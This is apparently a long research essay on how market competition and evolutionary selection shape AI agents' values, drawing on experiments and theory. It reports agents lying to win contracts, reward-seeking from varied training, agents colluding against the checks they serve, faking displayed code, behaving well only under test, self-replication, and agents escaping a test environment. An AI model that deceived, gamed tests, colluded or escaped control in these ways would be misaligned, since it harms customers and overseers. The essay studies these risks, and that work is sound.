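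The evidence on honesty is more mixed. Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, but three checks of the untrained model's pitches found between 18 and 26, so an increase of four is weak evidence of a change. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to about 49. Repeated checks differed by only one or two posts, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain that increase. On the same task, however, Llama became both more popular and more truthful.

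El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, income and education. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements again became more common on average. False claims in the election task did not become more common, and messages that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. How honest a model becomes therefore depends partly on its audience.

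El and Zou also had no equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. They compared each trained model only with the untrained one, but any further training might make a model less careful with facts. Training a third version on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. The simulated audience also couldn't look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know when a claim is false and punish it.

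### Which traits spread in training

Llama and Qwen may have moved in opposite directions because false details appeared alongside different qualities in their posts. Soubki and colleagues show how this can happen in a very simple program that learned which actions to choose. The reward always depended only on an action's quality, but a trait spread when they made it more common among the good actions and declined when they made it more common among the bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could neither spread nor decline. If false details tended to appear in Qwen's liveliest posts and in Llama's clumsiest, training for popularity would produce the results El and Zou found, though this is only a guess.

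The same model can also become better or worse behaved depending on what its developer rewards. Reflection applied its forecasting equation to misbehaviour and correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a general way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, regardless of the intended task.

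The simplest form of reinforcement learning, known as plain policy gradient, gives one way to see why. A model has to produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it, and each reinforcement raises a rare behaviour's probability only slightly. While a behaviour is rare, its share of outputs $\pi$ therefore grows roughly as

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = c\,\pi^2,$$

where $c$ combines the behaviour's advantage with the settings of the training run. A behaviour that starts at $\pi_0$ stays rare for a time of about $1/(c\pi_0)$ and then takes off. Suppose that a trick useful in only one environment starts at 1% of outputs there, while reward-seeking starts at 0.1% everywhere and has the same advantage. With one environment, the trick takes off ten times sooner. But if training is divided equally among 50 environments, each trick gets only a fiftieth of it, while reward-seeking benefits from all of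 it. Reward-seeking then takes off five times sooner than the tricks. The two are level at ten environments, which is the ratio of their starting shares.

If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many training environments to outcompete other dispositions. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, found a similar trade-off in its own toy model. Greater variety in training could make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary where it did so was close to a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales.

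Tests on real models have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

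This research bears on what competition could do to values, though it isn't about competition between agents. A habit of working out what the buyer will reward helps in every market, while a habit of inventing silicone watch cases helps in only one. An agent would also carry the more general habit into situations that its training never covered. A firm that trains one agent for many markets may therefore be more likely to change something like a value in that agent than a firm that trains it for one.

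### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also respond to competition by changing its own prompt. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had accurate information about its own abilities and costs, while the client, played by GPT-4o, had only what the bidders told it. In one scenario, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in ten days but would charge at least $6,500, so neither could honestly offer everything the client wanted.

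Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, as agents bidding for contracts. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, the models won 2% to 10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20% to 48% after it, with GPT-5 rising from 6% to 48%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose in all six models, by 12 to 20 percentage points.

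However, the agents had already said something false in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting, so they did not learn to lie from competition. The rewrite made them lie in more of their turns, and apparently more convincingly. They also seem to have known that they were lying. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own statements, those that had rewritten their instructions without any guidance recognised every deception that a separate auditing model had found. Agents that had been encouraged to deceive missed about 30% of theirs.

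Deception may not explain all of the jump in wins. Before the rewrite, each agent submitted one proposal, and the two bidders together won at most 16% of contracts, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. When agents debated over several turns, one of them always won. If the sessions after the rewrite were debates, a bidder could expect to win more often even if it had not become better at lying.

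In a smaller experiment, Ying and colleagues told some agents that dishonesty would ruin their reputation. With this warning, Gemini won every contract, and only about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% when it rewrote its instructions without guidance. But the warning did not make Gemini honest, since the turns that did contain falsehoods had more separate false claims than those of unguided agents.

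Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test whether a few honest agents could spread among deceivers. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and no client remembered who had lied. If clients did remember, a contractor that promised a website in 14 days and delivered it in 21 might struggle to win the next contract.

### Cooperation under selection

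Competition can also favour good behaviour. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied agents that could give up resources for another agent's larger benefit. After each generation, the top half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. It did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes noted that they couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how new agents wrote strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition addresses this problem.

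Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended a 2025 experiment by Richard Willis and others to four newer models, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier price agreement. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned them into programs. A population of 12 agents then evolved until all 12 had the same attitude. The population evolved by a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent.

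If payoffs made no difference in a Moran process, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so that share is the neutral baseline. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which aggressive agents took over.

| Model and way of eliciting strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 at the start | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 67% | 67% |
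| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct request | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after revising its strategies | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct request | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, business-style scenario | 24% | 65% | 77% |

Cooperators usually did well because they earned about 3 a round with each other, while aggressive agents earned much less among themselves. Errors weakened this advantage in the last column, where each move had a 10% chance of flipping, because a single accidental betrayal can start a long run of retaliation. If two copycats make random errors, they eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3.

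The cooperators succeeded partly because their opponents were weak. Aggressive strategies did much better after Sonnet 4.6 had criticised and revised its own strategies. A model that writes poor aggressive strategies will look cooperative in this test, whatever its values, because its aggressive agents keep losing.

Cooperation fares worse in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. After each set of games, users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. If they had copied at random, an average of about half would have chosen each instruction.

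| Game | Public-spirited, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Restraint in using a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

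Group size matters in the shared fund, which doubles all contributions and divides them equally. An agent in a group of four gets back half of each unit it contributes, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64 it gets back only 1/32, so it loses about 0.97. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of generous agents, which then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users choose the public-spirited instruction, the chance that an agent's randomly chosen partners all have that instruction is one in eight with three partners and about one in nine quintillion with 63.

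Large groups also make retaliation difficult. An agent in the two-player game can punish its opponent for cheating, but an agent in these groups knows only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so it can punish a cheat only by harming everyone. A market where many anonymous agents use the same computing service is more like these groups than like two sellers with a price agreement.

In this study, users' choices of model and instruction spread between generations, while the agents' own strategies stayed fixed. In the large groups, the combination of GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish instruction reached 65% of users in the shared-fund game and 80% in the disaster game. Users copied this combination for its payoffs, but in a real market they would also have spread the model's other tendencies. Willis and colleagues found that the outcome was sensitive to how strongly users favoured high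 earners, but that larger groups carried more risk of a bad result regardless.

### Why models give different results

Claude was the most cooperative of the three models that Vallinder and Hughes tested, and GPT-4o was the least. Among the four newer models in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. But successive models from one company can behave alike. In runs with a direct request and an even start, aggressive agents took over 4% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

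These experiments can't separate the effect of the values each company trains into its models from the effect of the models' skill on such differences. Zúñiga Bolívar had each model translate its own strategies into code, so a programming mistake could look like a difference in values. The two Gemini models also differed from each other, sometimes by more than models from different companies did. Each model's results came from a single set of 75 strategies, so another set might have given a different ranking.

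Cooperation can also change with details that shouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts described the payoffs as penalties, which were all multiplied by the same number within a game, from 0.01 to 1,000 across games. This scaling changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, even though it doesn't change which choice is best. Under the replicator equation, it changes only how fast a population's mix of strategies changes.

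At the lowest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. For Claude and Gemini, this reversed at higher stakes. Agents labelled "selfish" may therefore not behave selfishly at the stakes an experimenter chooses. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt, although the versions were not perfectly matched, because the Arabic and Chinese ones described penalties but then told the agent to maximise its reward.

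An evolutionary experiment run at one scale and in one language measures how selection acts on a model in that setting, and may not reveal a general tendency to cooperate. Similarly, the difference between Llama and Qwen in El and Zou's experiment may not hold across the two model families, since the experiment tested only one small model from each.

### Whether the changes carry over

A change in a model's values should show up outside the contest that produced it. If competing for customers made a model value truth less, the model should also be less truthful when it summarises a medical leaflet for someone who isn't buying anything. A model that has only learned to write winning sales pitches might summarise the leaflet as accurately as before.

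El and Zou tested their models on new products, but the task was still to sell them. Ying and colleagues went further, taking instructions that agents had written after one bidding scenario and trying them in nine others. Agents that had been encouraged to deceive did best. After that encouragement, Gemini and Qwen won every time, whereas Qwen won 67% of the time after honest guidance, a gap equivalent to three of the nine scenarios. This suggests that deceptive tactics transfer from one kind of contract to another. But all nine scenarios were competitions for contracts, the instructions allowed lying, and the measure was how often an agent won. An agent that is honest only when honesty helps it win could get the same score as one that has come to prefer deceiving people.

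Some evidence suggests that narrow training can affect behaviour more widely. El and Zou cite Jan Betley and others, who found that models trained on narrow, unsafe data began to behave harmfully or deceptively in other areas too. Good behaviour can spread similarly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained models to show traits such as truthfulness, then tested them in areas the training had not covered. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved in those areas and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Other models improved much less, possibly because they had less room to improve or needed better training data.

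Without tests like these, the experiments on competition mainly provide evidence about strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues changed only prompts, and Ying and colleagues' agents changed only their own instructions. The two 2026 studies of cooperation applied selection to programs that the models had already written. El and Zou did train the models themselves, but they made only one pass through about a thousand items per task, and no rivals adapted in response. Agents became useless at arithmetic after twenty-five rounds, so behaviour can deteriorate quickly, but nobody has yet kept language models competing and training for long enough to see whether their values deteriorate too.

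## Does it matter whether rivals can read one another's values?

Economists have also used theoretical models to study how competition changes values, following work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. In these models, agents choose whatever they like best but spread according to how much they earn. An agent that likes beating its rival may give up profit to do so, even though only profit helps it spread. Agents that want only profit often take over when nobody can see what anyone else wants, but usually don't when rivals can see it.

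### Two firms and a visible commitment

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that makes $q$ units while its rival makes $r$ earns $q(12-q-r)$, which is highest when $q=(12-r)/2$. If both firms want only profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose one firm always makes 6 units, perhaps because its owner cares about sales for their own sake. If the rival can see this, it does best to cut back to 3. The price falls to 3, the committed firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. If the rival can't see it, it keeps making 4, the price falls to 2, and the committed firm earns only 12. If both firms always make 6 units, the price is zero.

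| | Against an ordinary firm | Against a committed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment visible: an ordinary firm earns | 16 | 9 |
| Commitment visible: a committed firm earns | 18 | 0 |
| Commitment hidden: an ordinary firm earns | 16 | 8 |
| Commitment hidden: a committed firm earns | 12 | 0 |

When firms can see one another's commitments, the contest works like the Hawk-Dove game. If a share $p$ of firms are committed, a committed firm earns $18(1-p)$ on average and an ordinary one earns $16(1-p)+9p$. The population settles at $p=2/11$, where the two are equal. Everyone then earns about 14.7, less than the 16 they would earn if they all wanted only profit. When commitments are hidden, committed firms earn less than ordinary ones whatever their share, so they can't invade.

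The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* give the general reason. Opponents who can see agents' preferences behave differently towards agents with different preferences. Otherwise, all agents face the same behaviour, and the one that acts most like a profit-seeker earns the most.

### Biases that rivals sometimes notice

Rivals may also see a commitment only some of the time. Let $v$ be the chance that a rival notices that a firm will always make $4+e$ units. A rival that notices cuts back by $e/2$, and the committed firm earns $16+2e-e^2/2$. Otherwise it earns $16-e^2$. The average is

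$$16+2ve-\left(1-\frac{v}{2}\right)e^2.$$

When $e$ is small, $e^2$ is much smaller, so a slight commitment raises earnings however rarely rivals notice it. But the gain can be tiny. If rivals notice 10% of the time, the best commitment is about 0.1 extra units, which raises earnings from 16 to about 16.01. Always making 6 units raises earnings only if rivals notice more than two-thirds of the time.

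Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why this pattern is so common. A bias affects an agent's earnings directly, through its own choices, and indirectly, through others' responses. A small bias barely lowers its earnings directly, because the agent is still close to its best choice, but the responses may affect them a good deal. Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), shows that some amount of almost any kind of bias helps in almost every game. Pure payoff-seekers therefore don't take over if preferences are visible, and may not do so even if others observe them imperfectly.

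Which values benefit an agent depends on the contest. Heifetz and colleagues modeled firms that vary in how much they care about each other's profit. If each unit a rival makes lowers a firm's price by a quarter as much as a unit of its own, the population converges on mild spite, with each firm valuing a loss of 9 to its rival as much as a gain of 1 to itself. If the rival's output instead raises the firm's price by the same amount, as might happen between a phone maker and an app maker, the population converges on mild altruism, with each firm valuing a gain of 7 to the other as much as a gain of 1 to itself.

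So making the values of AI systems visible might favour kindness between systems whose work is more valuable together, but hostility between those that sell the same service.

These predictions assume that any two preferences lead to exactly one equilibrium, that every degree of bias is present at the start, and that preferences vary along only one scale. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed any preferences. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the three showed that when preferences are visible, a population can be stable only if its outcome is efficient. For the two firms, that means each makes 3 units and earns 18. When preferences are hidden, a stable population must be at a Nash equilibrium, where each firm makes 4 units and earns 16.

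When a population earns less than it could, newcomers can invade it by treating existing members as those members treat one another while cooperating among themselves. In the example, the newcomers would earn 3 units whenever they met one another. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes this kind of invasion but adds that such strategies are harder to learn and carry out than simply pursuing a goal, which may affect whether they spread.

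The outcome therefore depends on both whether rivals can see agents' values and which values developers can give them. Letting rivals see the values makes the firms poorer if agents can differ only in how stubborn they are, but it can make the firms richer if agents can have any values, including ones that lead them to cooperate only with their own kind.

### When like meets like

Even with hidden values, pure profit-seeking can lose if agents tend to meet their own kind. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, studied a large population whose members meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be what an agent earns by doing $x$ when its opponent does $y$, and let $\sigma$ be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another of its kind. Agents that try to maximise

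$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y)+\sigma\,\pi(x,x)$$

can then resist any newcomers that behave differently, provided that these agents have only one best reply to their own behaviour. The first part of the formula is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if its opponent did the same as it does, which resembles Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

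In the two-firm market, such agents each make $12/(3+\sigma)$ units. If $\sigma$ is one half, they make about 3.43 and earn 17.6. A newcomer that makes 4 earns 18.3 against them, but half its meetings are with its own kind, where it earns 16. Its average is 17.1, which is less than 17.6, so it can't spread. If $\sigma$ is zero, the agents simply seek profit and each makes 4.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that this theory favours moral agents over altruists, who care about what the other side earns. They found that Alger and Weibull's definition counts a moral population as stable even when the game has no equilibrium and earnings are therefore undefined. When Akdeniz and colleagues changed the definition to exclude such cases, either altruists won or the difference between the two types nearly disappeared.

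In the two-firm market, the two motives always led to the same output. A firm that cares half as much about its rival's profit as about its own also makes 3.43 units. Selection therefore favours neither motive, and the mix of the two could drift, as it could with the copycats that acted alike for different reasons. Alger and Weibull note that, for the same reason, no type can resist every newcomer if agents can have any preferences.

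For AI systems, $\sigma$ would depend on which agents deal with each other. It could be high if a company's agents worked mostly with copies of themselves, and it would be close to zero in an open market where each agent met thousands of different ones.

### Programs that read one another

One program can read another's code, whereas firms have to guess at each other's intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied contests in which each side submits a program that receives the other side's program before it acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither side could earn more by submitting a different one.

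*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his examples, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a single meeting under the earlier price agreement, undercutting normally earns more whatever the other side does. But two CliqueBots keep the agreement and earn 3 each. A CliqueBot undercuts any other program, which then earns at most 1, so neither side gains by switching to a different program.

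CliqueBots can also invade a population of undercutters. A CliqueBot earns 1 against an undercutter, the same as another undercutter would, but 3 against another CliqueBot. This advantage is very small while CliqueBots are rare and meet at random. CliqueBot is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code makes two otherwise identical CliqueBots undercut each other.

A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't find one within a set length. No opponent can exploit it, since it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

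The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Proving that a statement would be true if it were provable is enough to prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So it is provable, and both programs cooperate.

Such reasoning is hard even when the programs are only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues found that programs one would expect to cooperate may defect, and vice versa. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled that question in November 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

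Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and under the replicator equation. They regard this as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work might collude against the people who rely on those checks. Cooperation can also harm customers, since two CliqueBots that keep a price agreement form a cartel.

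Readable programs would also weaken the link between values and success. In the two-firm example, the committed firm gained because it visibly wanted something other than profit. But an owner who wanted only profit could earn the same 18 by submitting a program that always made 6 units. A rival that reads the program learns the strategy but not why the owner chose it, and a CliqueBot treats its copy the same way whether a charity or a fraudster submitted it. Reliable commitments would therefore favour decoupling, since owners with different values could use the same programs. They might also remove one of Millidge's conditions for cooperative values by making cheating impossible.

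### Language models in open-source games

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents built on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others could mislead their opponents when it helped. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and then wrote a new one, and the new programs could read each other during play.

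Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average scores into the replicator equation to see which type of agent would spread. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the price agreement, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

The result was different in the Coin Game, where two players collect coloured coins on a grid. Players gain one point for taking a coin of their own colour and lose two when their opponent takes one of that colour. Agents that only maximised their score took over every mix that included them, and the cooperative and deceptive agents died out. How well each of the three sets of instructions did therefore depended on the game, even though both games reward cooperation and every agent could read its opponent's code.

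The study provides less evidence about the effect of reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later, when the agents could adjust to what had already happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, they came to rely on simple strategies like the copycat's, which work without access to code. The main experiments also didn't include a version with hidden code for comparison, so repeated play may explain much of the cooperation.

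The evolution was also calculated, using a fixed table of scores, so no agent adapted as the population changed. All the agents ran on one model, so only their instructions could spread.

The deceptive agents were allowed to hide their intentions from anyone reading the code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In a separate test, models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string. o4-mini is from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But none of these programs was written to mislead readers.

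### Whether rivals can trust what they read

An agent could display one program and run another. Suppose it shows CliqueBots a copy of their own code but then undercuts them. It earns 5 each time, while they earn 3 with each other, so it spreads. If a check exposes the fake with probability $d$, the CliqueBot undercuts too and the faker earns 1. On average the faker earns

$$5(1-d)+d=5-4d,$$

which is below 3 only if $d$ is more than one half. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this problem by running the programs themselves. Competing companies could do something similar by letting a host they both trusted run their programs.

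The two-firm market has the same problem. A firm that persuaded its rival that it would make 6 units, and then made 4.5, would earn 20.25 instead of 18. If any firm could do this, rivals would ignore such claims, and a firm that really was committed would gain nothing by saying so. Heifetz and colleagues discuss the economist Robert Frank's answer, that a signal can stay believable if faking it has a drawback. A liar who never blushed would be more convincing, but the conscious control needed to suppress a blush might slow the liar's reactions to danger.

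A further difficulty is that AI systems' values aren't written out in code. If a short program uses a language model to decide whether to keep an agreement, reading the program reveals almost nothing about what it will do. The decision depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can read the model's values from them. Rivals could test the model's behaviour instead, but a model that recognised the test might behave well only while being tested.

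However, rivals can check that their weights are identical without understanding them. Two agents could prove that they run on the same model and cooperate for that reason, as CliqueBots do, even if neither owner knows what the model values. They would also have to compare instructions, because copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other's work when their instructions conflicted. Even a little extra training by one owner would make the weights differ, just as an extra space makes two CliqueBots differ.

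Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude in their review of this research, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure payoff-seeking only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. An open market of AI agents that cannot read one another's weights could nearly meet these conditions. Agents that behaved like profit-seekers would then have the advantage, whatever they valued.

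## Who decides which AI systems are copied?

In theoretical models of competition, agents that earn more usually leave more copies. People still make most of the decisions about which real AI systems are copied. Developers choose which version to release, and customers choose which to keep using. They could favour an honest agent even if a ruthless one would earn more. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about how long people will keep this choice and how much it protects them.

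### Breeders and ecosystems

The exchange began in April, when the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon be capable of Darwinian evolution. In what they call a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems best able to spread in an open environment become more common, and human control weakens.

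*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a simulation called Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. In Tierra, self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time, and nobody picks the winners. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites that lived off other parasites.

Müller and colleagues think breeding could turn into something like this. Animal breeders mostly select for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and people control cattle largely because people are more intelligent. The three researchers expect this selection to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

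Developers can also lose control of copying by publishing a model's weights, which anyone can then modify and copy. The developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may prefer versions that get past filters. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology."

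Attempts to regain control can then backfire. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and ten of them hide better than the rest. A sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the better hidden ones, leaving about ten ordinary copies and five better hidden ones. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 in the same proportions, a second sweep will leave a population in which about 96% are the better hidden kind. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Only a sweep that catches every copy avoids the problem, so the three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

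Escaped copies would still need a source of variation, since exact copies cannot evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one possibility from the April paper, in which a language model predicts what it needs to survive and replicate, then finds and adds the code. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from distant relatives.

### The case that AI is domesticated

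The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already made the opposing case in *the selfish machine*, a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness. Boudry and Friederich argue that whether selection favors selfishness depends on who chooses the parents, which the minimal conditions don't specify.

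Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest Darwinian cases, small undirected changes pass from parent to offspring and nobody plans which survive. AI developers make large changes on purpose. They also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and choose among versions with some foresight. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference.

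Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing weakens natural selection, while Müller and colleagues argue that it speeds up evolution. Both could be right, because borrowing blurs the boundaries between lineages but also lets a trick for evading control spread quickly to many of them.

Strong competition need not change the outcome, because companies compete to offer what buyers and regulators demand. Flying became much safer over decades of competition between airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. But breeders also worked for millennia without understanding heredity, and although they sometimes produced a poisonous potato, they still chose which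 plants to breed.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated does not mean safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision, many generations of competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

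Boudry condensed *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* into a commentary, which the journal published in July. The essay argues that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, and such differences in taste make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. As for intelligence, chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

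The chess comparison is weak because a chess program is skilled only at chess, whereas agents that write code and use the internet are improving at the skills an escape would require. The point about many breeders is stronger, but it depends on the breeders wanting different things. If every buyer rewards the same trait, many breeders will select for the same trait that a single breeder would.

They also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes a step further because its graders also evolve, although people supply the fixed examples that a new grader for programming must pass.

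### What breeders can't see

In their reply to the commentary, Müller and colleagues argued that even careful breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, breeders can judge them only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. A developer who tries it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

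In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but says that all breeders faced it until recently. A hidden flaw in an AI model could endanger more people than one in a dog, because every copy of the model has the flaw on the day of release, whereas a dog endangers only the people around it.

Rare failures can occur without evolution, and tests don't necessarily make hidden failures more common. A test removes versions of an AI system that misbehave openly, but versions that misbehave only in secret pass it, as do versions that never misbehave. The secretly misbehaving versions become more common relative to the harmless ones only if their misbehaviour helps them get copied in some other way, such as by winning customers.

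Boudry thinks that deception helps an animal reproduce, but that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Companies that find deceptive behaviour train it out of the next version. This argument is less convincing for agents in a market. In the bidding experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents won more contracts after they began making false claims in more of their turns. An owner who copied the winning instructions would have spread the false claims too.

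The reply by Müller and colleagues also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They say evolution did not cause this behaviour, but the behaviour could open the way to an ecosystem. A reader of Boudry's second essay raised a real incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had lost control of what its agents did, but it could still decide which versions to train and release. The agents therefore remained domesticated by Boudry's definition, which means that domestication is compatible with a serious loss of control.

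Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He expects docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones, which would work only if the docile systems kept up with them.

### Danger without selfishness

Most of this dispute is about whether AI will become selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that framing in a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, stating in its title that selfishness is not why evolutionary AI is dangerous. Selection can cause harm without selfishness. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, selection for short answers made agents useless at arithmetic, although none was pursuing its own interest. Proving that AI systems will stay unselfish would therefore not remove all of the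 risk.

A regulator could instead ask whether a system is able to evolve at all. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system creates new instances by itself |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist |
| Variation | The system or its surroundings can rewrite, retrain or merge these |
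| Selection | Rewards, profit, engagement or evasion affect what survives |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar tools |

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent so an investigator could trace a bad trait to its source. They could not release agents that rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

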